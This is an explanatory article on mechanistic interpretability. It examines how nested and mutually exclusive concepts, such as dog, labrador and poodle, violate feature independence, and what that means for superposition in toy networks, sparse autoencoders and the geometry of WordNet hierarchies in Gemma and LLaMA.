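# Nested and Mutually Exclusive Concepts as Violations of Feature Independence

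## What it means for features to be independent, nested or exclusive

Concepts often contain or exclude one another. For example, every labrador is a dog, and no labrador is a poodle. Neural networks such as large language models represent many concepts related in these ways. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a trained network computes from its internal activity, look for such concepts inside the network. In much of their theory, they assume that each concept occurs independently of the others. That assumption is false for dogs and labradors, which affects how a network stores the two concepts and what researchers find when they use a common tool, the sparse autoencoder, to read them back out.

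### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

For each word or word fragment that it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers at every layer. This list is the activation vector, and its length is the number of dimensions, typically hundreds or thousands. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is a dog". On the usual account each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

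x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present and is zero when it is absent. This account, the linear representation hypothesis, is an idealisation. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, cite supporting evidence from concepts such as the language of a text or a particular landmark. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, point to exceptions such as the days of the week, which form a circle in two dimensions.

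A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to need many more features than that. *Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks trained on artificial data. Overlap causes what they call interference. For example, if the directions for "labrador" and "legal text" overlap, a labrador registers faintly as legal text. Interference can be kept low because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so overlaps can be small. If features are also sparse, meaning that each is rarely on, they rarely interfere with one another.

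Because of superposition, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a two-layer network that researchers train on the activation vectors to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns x into a longer list of non-negative numbers z₁, z₂, …, zₘ, the *latents*, most of which should be zero. Its decoder holds one direction per latent and adds these directions up, in proportion to the latents, to form a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises a sum of two parts:

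loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies essentially this objective and fixes every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. A penalty on total activation is called an L1 penalty, while an L0 penalty counts the active latents. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty term and instead keeps only the k largest latents on each input. None of these versions has a term for which latents are active *together*, so any effect of nesting or exclusion comes through the data.

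### Independence, implication and exclusion

Independence means that a separate coin flip decides whether each feature is on. Feature i comes up with probability pᵢ whatever the other coins do, so joint probabilities are products:

P(i and j both on) = pᵢpⱼ

and likewise for any larger set of features. The basic experiments of Elhage and colleagues used data of this kind, in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They did not think real data looked like that. They ran further experiments with correlated features and described correlation as essential to understanding superposition in the real world. Later work has mostly stayed with sparse, uncorrelated features all the same, according to Prieto and colleagues, who consider the resulting theory incomplete for realistic text.

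Nested features break the product rule by occurring together too often. A *child* feature implies its *parent* if

P(parent on | child on) = 1

so that P(dog | labrador) = 1, although P(labrador | dog) is far below 1. Under independence P(dog | labrador) would be no higher than P(dog). *Sibling* features, the children of one parent, may break the rule the other way. They are mutually exclusive if

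P(both siblings on) = 0

where independence would require a small positive number. Implication is not confined to taxonomies of animals. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, study it in spelling, where the feature for the word "short" implies the feature "starts with S".

Whether two features exclude each other also depends on what counts as one input. No animal is both a labrador and a poodle, but a page about a dog show may well mention both. Prieto and colleagues record which words occur in a block of 20 consecutive pieces of text, and breed names would tend to occur together in such data. The word "labrador" would also not strictly imply the word "dog", since a writer can use the first without the second. The definitions above concern features such as "this animal is a dog", which is on for a labrador whether or not the word "dog" appears.

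A *tree-structured model* generates data with these relations built in. Each feature is a node in a tree. The model randomly turns the root on or off, then samples a child only if its parent is on. So P(labrador) = P(dog) × P(labrador | dog), and each extra level in a chain such as animal, dog, labrador adds another factor to the product. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial data for testing SAEs, implements this model in three steps. It samples whether each feature is on, sets a child to zero if its parent is off, and randomly keeps one of any exclusive siblings that are on together.

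These steps make the child features turn on less often. If a breed has a coin probability of 0.1 and its parent is on in 5% of inputs, the breed is on in 0.5% of inputs. With nine mutually exclusive siblings that have the same coin probability, the random choice between them lowers this to about 0.33%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore raise the coin probabilities to approximately compensate.

Other versions of the model have no contest between siblings. In the "anticorrelated" sets of Elhage and colleagues, either every feature is off or exactly one, chosen at random, is on. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) adds an explicit parent to such a set, and whenever the parent is on, exactly one of its two children is on too.

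### Why correlation is a poor guide

Suppose that 5% of inputs concern a dog, and that every dog belongs to exactly one of ten equally common breeds. Then P(dog) = 0.05, and each breed has probability 0.005. The correlation between two on/off features with probabilities p and q is

(P(both on) − pq) / √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

For dog and labrador, P(both on) is simply P(labrador), so the numerator is 0.005 − 0.00025 and the correlation comes to about 0.31. For labrador and poodle the numerator is 0 − 0.000025, and the correlation is about −0.005. The same figures, as counts in a million inputs:

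| Pair | Both on, if independent | Both on, in the tree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and labrador | 250 | 5,000 | 0.31 |
| Labrador and poodle, all inputs | 25 | 0 | −0.005 |
| Labrador and poodle, among the 50,000 dogs | 500 | 0 | −0.11 |

Two mutually exclusive features can have a correlation close to zero if both are rare, because they would seldom occur together even if they were independent. For example, if Labradors and poodles never occur together and each is present with probability p, their correlation is −p/(1 − p), the lowest possible value. At p = 0.005 this is about −0.005, which a reader scanning a table of correlations would take for zero. Among 10,000 inputs, independence predicts only 0.25 joint occurrences, so finding none is little evidence of exclusion. The exclusion becomes visible only when the sample is restricted to dogs, where each breed has probability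 0.1 and the correlation is about −0.11.

The correlation produced by implication can weaken in the same way. With a hundred equally common breeds instead of ten, the correlation between "dog" and "labrador" drops to about 0.10, although every labrador is still a dog. Sibling features that don't exclude each other can also be positively correlated. Suppose "labrador" and "puppy" each apply to a tenth of dogs, independently of one another. Their correlation is zero among dogs but about +0.10 over all inputs, because both features occur only when a dog is present. A modest positive correlation may therefore mean that one feature implies the other or only that the two share a parent, and the conditional probabilities distinguish these cases.

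### Sparsity is a separate assumption

Theories of superposition usually assume both sparsity, which limits how many features are on at once, and independence, which concerns which features are on together. Even very sparse features can be far from independent, because nested features can be arbitrarily sparse. If every probability in the example is divided by 100, so that dogs appear in one input in 2,000, the correlation between dog and labrador rises slightly, to 0.32. The two features then occur together 2,000 times as often as independence predicts, up from 20 times.

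Some arguments about sparse features depend on independence, even when they appear to rely only on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues split the average error of their toy network by how many features are on, and show that inputs with two or more features on contribute less and less as features become rarer. This lets them analyse features one at a time. But a labrador feature is never on alone, however rare labradors are, because the dog feature is always on as well.

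Chanin and colleagues separated the two assumptions in an experiment. They trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features, and when the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then changed only the dependence, by making one feature fire only when another did while keeping its overall rate at 5%. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features but no longer recovered the nested pair correctly.

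Mathematicians encountered the same distinction earlier in dictionary learning, the general problem of finding a set of directions whose sparse sums can rebuild the data. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018) recount in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* that the first proof that an efficient algorithm can succeed assumed each feature is on independently with probability k/m, where m is the number of features and about k are on at a time. Later proofs loosened this assumption, and they differ in which kind of dependence they allow.

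In *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013) contrast methods that rely on independence with their own, which relies on sparsity. Their method still requires that features occur together at most a constant times as often as independence predicts. Exclusive features always meet this condition because they never occur together, but nested features may not. For example, every labrador is a dog, so the two features occur together 1/P(dog) times as often as independence predicts, and this ratio grows without limit as dogs become rarer.

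Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan study arbitrary patterns of active features. Their proof requires every set of three features to occur together in at least a few samples. They also construct a case in which every pair of features occurs together but some triples don't, and more than one dictionary fits the data. Nested features can meet the three-feature condition, but exclusive features such as labrador and poodle can't, because they never occur together. Peng and colleagues instead assume that, for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other. Exclusive features satisfy this assumption. Nested features need a separate theorem because they violate it, as when every labrador is also a dog.

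These conditions guarantee recovery. If the data violate one of them, the proof no longer applies, but a dictionary trained on the data may still recover the features.

### The network and the dictionary

When an SAE trained on a language model treats dogs and labradors oddly, the cause may lie in the model or in the SAE. One question is how the model stores features that depend on each other. It might, for instance, build a specific concept on top of a general one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) takes up a proposal in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus another vector. The other question is what the SAE does with such features. Hindupur and colleagues argue that every SAE design carries assumptions about how concepts are arranged, so two designs applied to the same model can reveal different concepts.

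The distinction matters because of two observations about SAEs. In *feature splitting*, several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent of a smaller dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported a case in which separate latents for the digits, letters and encoded plain text of base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) replaced a single base64 latent. In *feature absorption*, a latent for a general concept does not fire on some instances because a more specific latent includes the general direction. For example, Chanin and colleagues examined a "starts with S" latent that did not fire on the word "short". Dorrell thinks the network probably does have a general concept of base64 despite the split, because the SAE's training objective would split a hierarchy even if the network represented it.

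Implication also leaves some doubt about what there is to recover. Peng and colleagues point out that one can rewrite a nested pair without changing any activation vector. In the simplest case,

f_dog w_dog + f_lab w_lab = (f_dog + f_lab) w_dog + f_lab (w_lab − w_dog)

On the left, the labrador feature has the direction w_lab. On the right, its direction is w_lab − w_dog, roughly "what makes a labrador different from other dogs", and the dog feature is stronger on labradors to compensate. Both versions use two features for a labrador and one for a dog of no particular breed, and each feature is on for the same inputs in both. If an input could contain a labrador but no dog, the right-hand version would turn on the dog feature anyway, which would be a reason to reject it. Because every labrador is a dog, the activations determine when the labrador feature is on but not its direction.

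## How small networks store nested and mutually exclusive features

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a language model represents, so it is hard to check how the model arranges a nested pair. Researchers therefore also study small networks trained on artificial features. They choose how often each feature is on and which features are on together, and they can read each feature's direction from the trained weights.

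### The toy model

Much of this work uses the network that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The network takes a list of feature values f, compresses it into a shorter vector x, and tries to rebuild the list:

x = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Column i of the matrix W is wᵢ, the direction of feature i, so x is a sum of feature directions like the activation vector of a language model. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far x points along each direction. The list b holds one constant per feature, its bias, and the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the average squared difference between f and f̂ small. For a single feature, the output is

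f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum in the middle is the interference from other active features. If the directions for features i and j are more than a right angle apart, wᵢ·wⱼ is negative. When j is active and i is absent, j pushes the output for i below zero and ReLU resets it to zero, so the interference does no harm. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it weakens the output for features that are present. Elhage and colleagues show that without ReLU, the network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

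### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest example of superposition, two features share one dimension, with weights 1 and −1 and no biases. Then x = f₁ − f₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(f₁ − f₂) and ReLU(f₂ − f₁). If only one feature is on, the network rebuilds it exactly. If both are on at strength 1, they cancel. The network then outputs zero for both, with a squared error of 2. For on/off features the expected error is therefore 2 × P(both on), which depends heavily on how the features are related:

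| Pair | P(both on) | Error with weights 1 and −1 | Error if one feature is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.05 each | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Mutually exclusive, 0.05 each | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Child at 0.05 and its parent | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the error when the network gives the dimension to one feature and always reports the other as absent. In the nested pair, the dropped feature is the child. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through the independent case and finds that opposite weights give the lower error whenever each feature is on less than half the time. When Elhage and colleagues trained such networks on independent features, they saw a sharp switch to opposite weights as the features became rarer. For a nested pair, opposite weights give twice the error of dropping the child,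 however rare the child is.

A nested pair can share a dimension with less error if both weights have the same sign. Suppose that 10% of inputs contain a dog and half of those dogs are labradors. Let "dog" have weight 0.8 and bias 0, and let "labrador" have weight 1 and bias −0.8. Then the shared dimension's value, x, is 0 without a dog, 0.8 for a dog of another breed, and 1.8 for a labrador. The labrador output is correct in all three cases. The dog output is 0, 0.64 and 1.44 where it should be 0, 1 and 1, so the expected squared error is about 0.016, a third of the error from dropping "labrador". The scheme relies on every labrador being a dog. A labrador that was not a dog would give x = 1, and the outputs would be 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "labrador".

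Shi and colleagues calculate that when two independent on/off features are stored with opposite weights, the best linear readout of x explains only half the variance of each, no matter how rare they are. Researchers often look for a feature by training a linear readout, called a linear probe, to detect it. A poor probe score does not show that the feature is missing, because a readout with a ReLU might recover it almost perfectly.

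### Sets of features that occur together or apart

Elhage and colleagues tested dependence between features by grouping them into sets. In a correlated set, a single random draw turns all the features on or off together, but each gets its own random strength between 0 and 1 when on. They compared this to the fur, ears and eyes that an image classifier might use to recognise animals. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is on at a time.

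"Toy Models of Superposition" describes networks trained with two hidden dimensions, so that the feature directions could be plotted. With two correlated pairs of features, the network placed the members of each pair at right angles, where they do not interfere with each other. Three correlated pairs could not all fit this way, so the network arranged the six features in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. With two anticorrelated pairs, the members of each pair pointed in opposite directions.

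Correlated features can also merge into a single direction. In the networks with three correlated pairs, all six features kept separate directions as long as each pair was on in less than about 5% of inputs. Between 5% and 15%, one pair merged, and at about 25% and above, all three did.

Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension, and they are always on or off together, with independent random strengths a and b. When they are on, weights of 1 and −1 give an average squared error of 1/3, and so does dropping one of the features. If both weights are 1/√2 instead, each output is the average (a + b)/2 and the error is only 1/12. The network keeps the average of the two strengths but loses their difference. But features that share a direction aren't necessarily correlated. Shi and colleagues recount a calculation by Tom McGrath for a version of the network without biases, in which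 two *independent* features also get roughly equal weights of 1/√2 if both are important and are on often enough.

In a larger network, Elhage and colleagues stored two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions. Each set formed its own nearly perpendicular basis, so features interfered mainly with those in the other set. If language models did the same, the features active in one kind of text might hardly interfere with one another, even though the model as a whole relied on superposition.

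Elhage and colleagues describe these layouts in terms of *tegum factors*, groups of features whose directions are perpendicular to those of every other group. Correlated features often fall in different tegum factors, while anticorrelated features tend to share one when there are too few dimensions for each feature to have its own. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) offers a theory of this separation and proves that if the features use up the full capacity of the hidden layer, each must lie inside one of several mutually perpendicular subspaces.

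None of these experiments includes a strict parent and child. A parent feature can occur without its child, as when a dog is not a labrador, but every feature in a correlated set implies every other. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with three hidden dimensions on two correlated sets of three features. The network began with a crude linear solution, in which features shared directions, and later separated the features. The researchers saw a resemblance to earlier work, in which the vectors for hierarchical features split during training.

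### Many exclusive features on a circle

Opposite weights fit two exclusive features into each dimension. If the features are strictly on or off, two dimensions can hold any number of them. Place m directions at equal angles around a circle, all of length r, and give every feature the same bias b. Neighbouring directions are 2π/m apart and overlap by r²cos(2π/m), more than any other pair. When one feature is on, its own output should be 1 and its neighbours' outputs should be 0:

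r² + b = 1

r²cos(2π/m) + b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

r² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/m))

b = −r²cos(2π/m)

The remaining features overlap less than the neighbours do, so ReLU sets their outputs to zero as well. When no feature is on, each output is ReLU(b), which is zero because b is not positive when m is at least 4. Three features need no bias if their directions have length 1 and are 120° apart, because the overlaps are then negative.

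| Exclusive features (m) | Squared length (r²) | Bias (b) | Strength below which a feature seems absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.45 | −0.45 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 5.24 | −4.24 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 507 | −506 | 0.998 |

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained networks with two hidden dimensions on small numbers of examples, each with 10,000 features, most of them absent. The networks memorised whole examples and placed each at one corner of a polygon. The examples behave like mutually exclusive features because the network receives only one at a time. Henighan and colleagues point out that a network with infinite numerical precision could memorise any number of perpendicular examples of equal length in this way. In practice, the vectors representing the examples were longest at about 30 examples and shrank rapidly beyond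 that.

The last column of the table shows what happens if features vary in strength. At strength s, a feature produces the output r²s + b, which equals s only when s is 1. With ten features on the circle, a feature at strength 0.9 comes out as 0.48, and any feature weaker than 0.81 comes out as 0. To reproduce every strength exactly, the network needs zero biases and directions of length 1 that are all at least a right angle apart. A plane has room for only four such directions.

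Noise is also a problem, because on a large circle each output is a small difference between large numbers. Noise in x with a standard deviation of 0.1 per dimension shifts each output by about 0.23 with ten features and by about 2.3 with a hundred. The shift with a hundred features is more than twice the difference between 0 and 1.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) shows how varying strengths increase the loss. Each input had exactly one of six features turned on, at a random strength between 0 and 1, and the network had two dimensions. Regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss in this kind of network, meaning that its slope is zero there. A pentagon that omits one of the six features has a loss of 0.069, and a hexagon with all six has a loss of 0.048. Storing four features perfectly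 and dropping two would give a loss of 0.111. Putting more exclusive features on the circle therefore still reduces the loss, but the network no longer reconstructs them exactly.

The circle also fails if features occur together. With ten features, two neighbours that were on at once would each produce an output of 5.24 instead of 1. "Dog" is on whenever any of its breeds is, so it can't go on the circle with them. It can instead have a vector of length 1 in a third dimension, perpendicular to the circle, with no bias on its output. The network then reconstructs the parent and any number of mutually exclusive on/off children exactly, even for a dog of none of the listed breeds.

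### Several groups of exclusive features

Real inputs have several aspects, such as the breed of a dog and the language of the text. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, model this with groups of features. Features in the same group are mutually exclusive, and the groups are independent of each other. They argue that mutual exclusion may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity, which only makes features less likely to occur together.

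In the main toy experiment, a network had 12 hidden dimensions to represent 40 features, divided into two groups of 20. Each group had one feature on in 75% of inputs and none in the rest, so most inputs had two features on. After training, feature directions within a group overlapped, while those from different groups were perpendicular. Each group occupied five dimensions, or four features per dimension. The network left 5.9% of the features' variance unexplained.

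The separation weakened when the groups were rarely active together. When Huang and Hahn made each group inactive in 75% of inputs, both were active in only about 6%, and directions from different groups began to overlap slightly. Separation also requires enough dimensions. They divided 40 features into groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 and varied the width of the network. With 16 dimensions, the network left 1.6% of the variance unexplained, and some features became perpendicular even within groups. With 12 dimensions, it left 6.6% unexplained. With only 10, the two larger groups had to share a subspace, and the unexplained variance rose to 16.6%. Each feature in a group of 15 is active less often than one in a group of five, so overlap between the larger groups does less damage.

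Each group resembles a set of siblings whose parent is active whenever any of them is, but the network never has to reconstruct that parent. The experiment therefore supports the idea that siblings share a subspace, but it doesn't show where a network would represent the parent.

### When interference helps

In the experiments so far, interference is mostly an error the network has to remove. Prieto and colleagues show that interference can be useful when features are correlated. If "December" often accompanies "Christmas", the network can represent them with overlapping directions, so that an active "December" strengthens the output for "Christmas".

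They first trained networks on twelve artificial on/off features representing the months. For each input, they picked a point in the year and made months near it more likely to be on than distant ones. Networks with fewer than six hidden dimensions arranged the months in a circle in calendar order. Those with six to ten dimensions arranged them in opposite pairs, like those of Elhage and colleagues, and those with twelve gave each month its own dimension. The statistics of the data were the same throughout, so correlation alone did not determine the geometry.

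Prieto and colleagues then used the 10,000 most frequent words of a Wikipedia corpus as features, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. The word "Beatles" was too rare for the network to give it a direction nearly to itself. The network explained more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" occurred in new text, but almost none when "Beatles" was the only word in the input. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the network's output for it. When related words occurred without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU kept that output near zero.

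Networks with 200 hidden dimensions grouped related words into clusters, such as sports or verbs. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Weight decay favours the purely linear solution that relies on shared directions, because the squared lengths of its features add up only to the number of dimensions, whereas removing interference with a ReLU requires a squared length of about 1 for every feature. Words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance still formed meaningful clusters, so a word's sensible position in a cluster does not mean that the network stores it well.

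Correlation also makes the arrangement more repeatable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares networks that differ only in their random starting point. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of class directions in each network, then correlates these values across networks. With six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between networks was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 when inputs were correlated in pairs and 0.92 when the correlation was global. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. Strong correlations in the data largely determine which features end up close together, which is largely a matter of chance when the data is uncorrelated.

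### From toy networks to language models

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks, and they suspect that the neat polygons are partly peculiar to their model. One reason for doubt is that a toy network has to rebuild every feature it receives, while a language model has to predict text. The language model may need the "dog" feature only to choose a likely next word, and as Shi and colleagues note, a later layer can use a feature without recovering its exact value. The training objective also affects the geometry. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model whose different objective favours one large overlapping block, where the ReLU network forms several small polygons.

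The effect of width also makes these results hard to extend to language models. The artificial months formed a circle or opposite pairs depending on how many dimensions they had, and nobody knows how many features share each dimension in a language model. Researchers also choose the features in a toy network, so these experiments can't show whether a language model has a separate feature for "dog" or only features for the breeds.

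Some of the predictions can be tested directly on language models. Huang and Hahn developed a method that searches for perpendicular subspaces without knowing the features, and it recovered the groups in their toy networks almost perfectly. They then applied it to GPT-2 Small, an early language model, replacing the activations in one subspace at a time with those from a different input. If the model stores a piece of information in a single subspace, only one of these replacements should change its answer. Their measure of this concentration runs from 0, when the effect is spread evenly, to almost 1, when it is confined to one subspace. It averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of five alternatives and 0.21 for random subspaces. The tests covered items that can take only one value at a time, such as the previous word or a name in the sentence, but not a taxonomy. Language models do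 arrange some categories as polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons, but Prieto and colleagues note that these are not the regular polytopes of the toy networks.

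## The geometry of taxonomies in language models

Reference works such as WordNet, a hand-built database of English words, record which concepts are kinds of which others, so researchers can look for parent and child concepts in a trained language model without first listing all its features. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) did this for more than 900 WordNet concepts. They predicted that the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus another vector at right angles to it, and their measurements of two models roughly agree.

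### A vector for "is an animal"

Researchers can find a direction for a concept with a natural opposite by subtracting word vectors. "Woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" both point roughly from male to female. "Is an animal" has no such pairs, because "dog" has no non-animal counterpart. Park and colleagues instead define a concept's vector by the effect it should have when added to the model's activation vector, a technique called steering.

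They study the last layer. There the model has an activation vector x for the text so far and a fixed vector g(y) for every token y, a word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The dot products of x with these vectors determine which token is likely to come next:

log(P(y₁)/P(y₀)) = x·(g(y₁) − g(y₀))

Adding a vector v to x changes these log odds by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), whatever the text.

The animal vector should make "robin" more likely relative to "table". It should not make "robin" more likely relative to "trout", since both are animals, or "table" more likely relative to "cloud". So all animal words must have the same dot product with the animal vector, and all other words must share a lower one. Park and colleagues place the origin so that the lower value is zero, and choose the vector's length so that

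v_animal·g(y) = ‖v_animal‖² if y is an animal word, and 0 if it is not

Angles between these vectors mean little without a fixed scale. Doubling every token vector along one axis and halving x along the same axis leaves the model's predictions unchanged but changes which vectors are perpendicular. Park and colleagues fix the scale by *whitening*. They subtract the average token vector, then rescale the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction. They transform x to compensate, so the predictions stay the same. Park, Choe and Veitch had earlier argued for a scale on which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, are perpendicular. They estimated that scale by whitening.

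### From steering to right angles

Steering from "bird" to "fish" should change which kind of animal the text is about, but not whether it is about an animal. Steering towards "animal" should not favour birds over fish. These requirements imply that the two steering directions are at right angles.

Suppose for simplicity that v_bird is the average of the vectors for all bird words. Every bird word is also an animal word, so each has the dot product ‖v_animal‖² with the animal vector, and so does their average:

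v_animal·v_bird = ‖v_animal‖²

v_animal·(v_bird − v_animal) = 0

The difference between child and parent is therefore perpendicular to the parent. The same holds for fish, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

v_animal·(v_fish − v_bird) = 0

so moving from bird to fish leaves the activation's dot product with the animal vector unchanged. Park and colleagues' own proof does not assume an average. They show that v_bird − v_animal is the vector for the choice between birds and other animals, and that adding v_animal must not affect this choice.

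The cosine between the parent and child vectors is ‖v_animal‖/‖v_bird‖, so they are not perpendicular. It is about 0.71 if the difference between them is as long as the parent vector. In a longer chain such as animal, dog, labrador, the step from "dog" to "labrador" is also perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "dog".

### Why exclusive categories form a simplex

Park and colleagues prove that the vectors of k mutually exclusive categories form a simplex if the model can give the categories any set of probabilities. A simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent, with k corners in k − 1 dimensions. If the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" lay on a single line, no step along it could make "fish" more likely without also changing the odds between "mammal" and "bird". If the vectors form a triangle, a step towards the "fish" corner, perpendicular to the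 opposite side, makes "fish" more likely and leaves those odds unchanged. By the same argument, each further category adds one dimension.

Toy networks could fit any number of exclusive on/off features around a circle because they only had to reconstruct whichever one was on. A language model needs nine dimensions to be able to assign any relative probabilities to ten breeds. The theorem does not determine the side lengths of the simplex or require exclusive categories to point in opposite directions, although pairs of exclusive features did so in the toy networks.

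### The measurements

Park and colleagues mainly tested Gemma-2B, an open-weight Google model with 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They kept the WordNet concepts with at least 50 vocabulary words, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. Each concept's word list includes the words of all its descendants, so "dog" is on the lists for both "mammal" and "animal". To estimate a concept's vector, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction along which the listed words have nearly the same value but lie far from other words.

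To check the vectors on new words, the researchers estimated each one from 70% of its list and tested it on the other 30%. They divided each dot product by the squared length of the concept vector, so the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. Held-out members averaged close to 1 for most concepts, and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the average for held-out members dropped to about 0. A vector estimated from some mammals therefore generalises to other mammals. But random words are seldom closely related to the concept, so this test gives little evidence about whether the vector separates mammals from birds.

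The cosine between each parent and the child-minus-parent difference was also close to 0 for both nouns and verbs. Results for the nouns were similar in LLaMA-3-8B, a model from Meta. The right angles depended on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred the Gemma vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to 0.

Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of steering. Adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. It changed the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06 on average. Individual pairs of mammal and reptile words changed more, with a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to multiply or divide the odds by about 3.4. Since the change in log odds is the same for every text, these figures are another measurement of angles at the last layer. Park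 and colleagues also estimated the vectors from all the words, with none held out.

### The same shapes from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that these shapes appear in high-dimensional spaces by default. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, since their cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.02. Whitening brings the word vectors even closer to perpendicular. In a model with at least as many dimensions as words, it could make them all exactly perpendicular, and then even an invented hierarchy would pass the test.

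Their example has six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a, on its own, a "lant". Then

v_blegg = (a + b + c)/3

v_lant = a

v_blegg·(v_lant − v_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The difference between the child and parent vectors is perpendicular to the parent, even though the categories are meaningless. This result takes the blegg vector to be the average of a, b and c, as Park and colleagues' rule for vector length requires. Golechha and colleagues write it as the sum a + b + c, which would give a dot product of −2 instead of 0.

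Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can make its token vectors only approximately perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues therefore ran Park and colleagues' code on three controls:

- **Emotions.** They grouped words under joy, sadness and other emotions. The words for joy centred on zero along the sadness direction, although one might expect opposites to have negative values.
- **Nonsense.** They made five groups of about a hundred unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These groups gave similar right angles and also formed simplices.
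- **An untrained model.** They replaced Gemma's token vectors with random ones, and the animal categories still showed both patterns.

A shorter companion post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reports the emotion and nonsense controls and concludes that the right angles occur practically everywhere.

In a comment on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reader raises another problem, this one with a plot that shows mammal words lying in the direction of both "animal" and "mammal". Mammal words help determine both directions, so they would end up there anyway. The reader notes that the nonsense version of the plot has the same flaw.

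### What Park and colleagues' baselines rule out

Park and colleagues ran several baselines of their own, most of which use shuffled token vectors. Shuffling turns each WordNet category into a random group of words, much like the nonsense categories.

| Measurement | Real vectors and parents | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out words along their concept's vector | Near 1 | Near 0 when shuffled |
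| Child-minus-parent and parent, all words | Near 0 | Near 0 when shuffled |
| Child-minus-parent and parent, separate 70% samples | Near 0 | About −0.2 when shuffled |
| Child-minus-parent and parent, random concept as parent | Near 0 | Far from 0 |
| Cosine between siblings | Clearly positive | Near 0 when shuffled |

Shuffled vectors give the same right angles as real ones when all words are included. This supports the objection, because shuffling leaves the word lists nested, and nested lists are enough to produce a right angle, as in the blegg example.

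Park and colleagues then estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. For perpendicular word vectors of equal length, the expected cosine is about −0.24 if the child has half of its parent's words and −0.10 if it has a tenth. The cosine moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors, roughly nine times the standard deviation for random directions, but stayed near 0 for the real ones. It probably stayed there because words of the same kind have similar vectors, so two different samples of animal words have nearly the same average.

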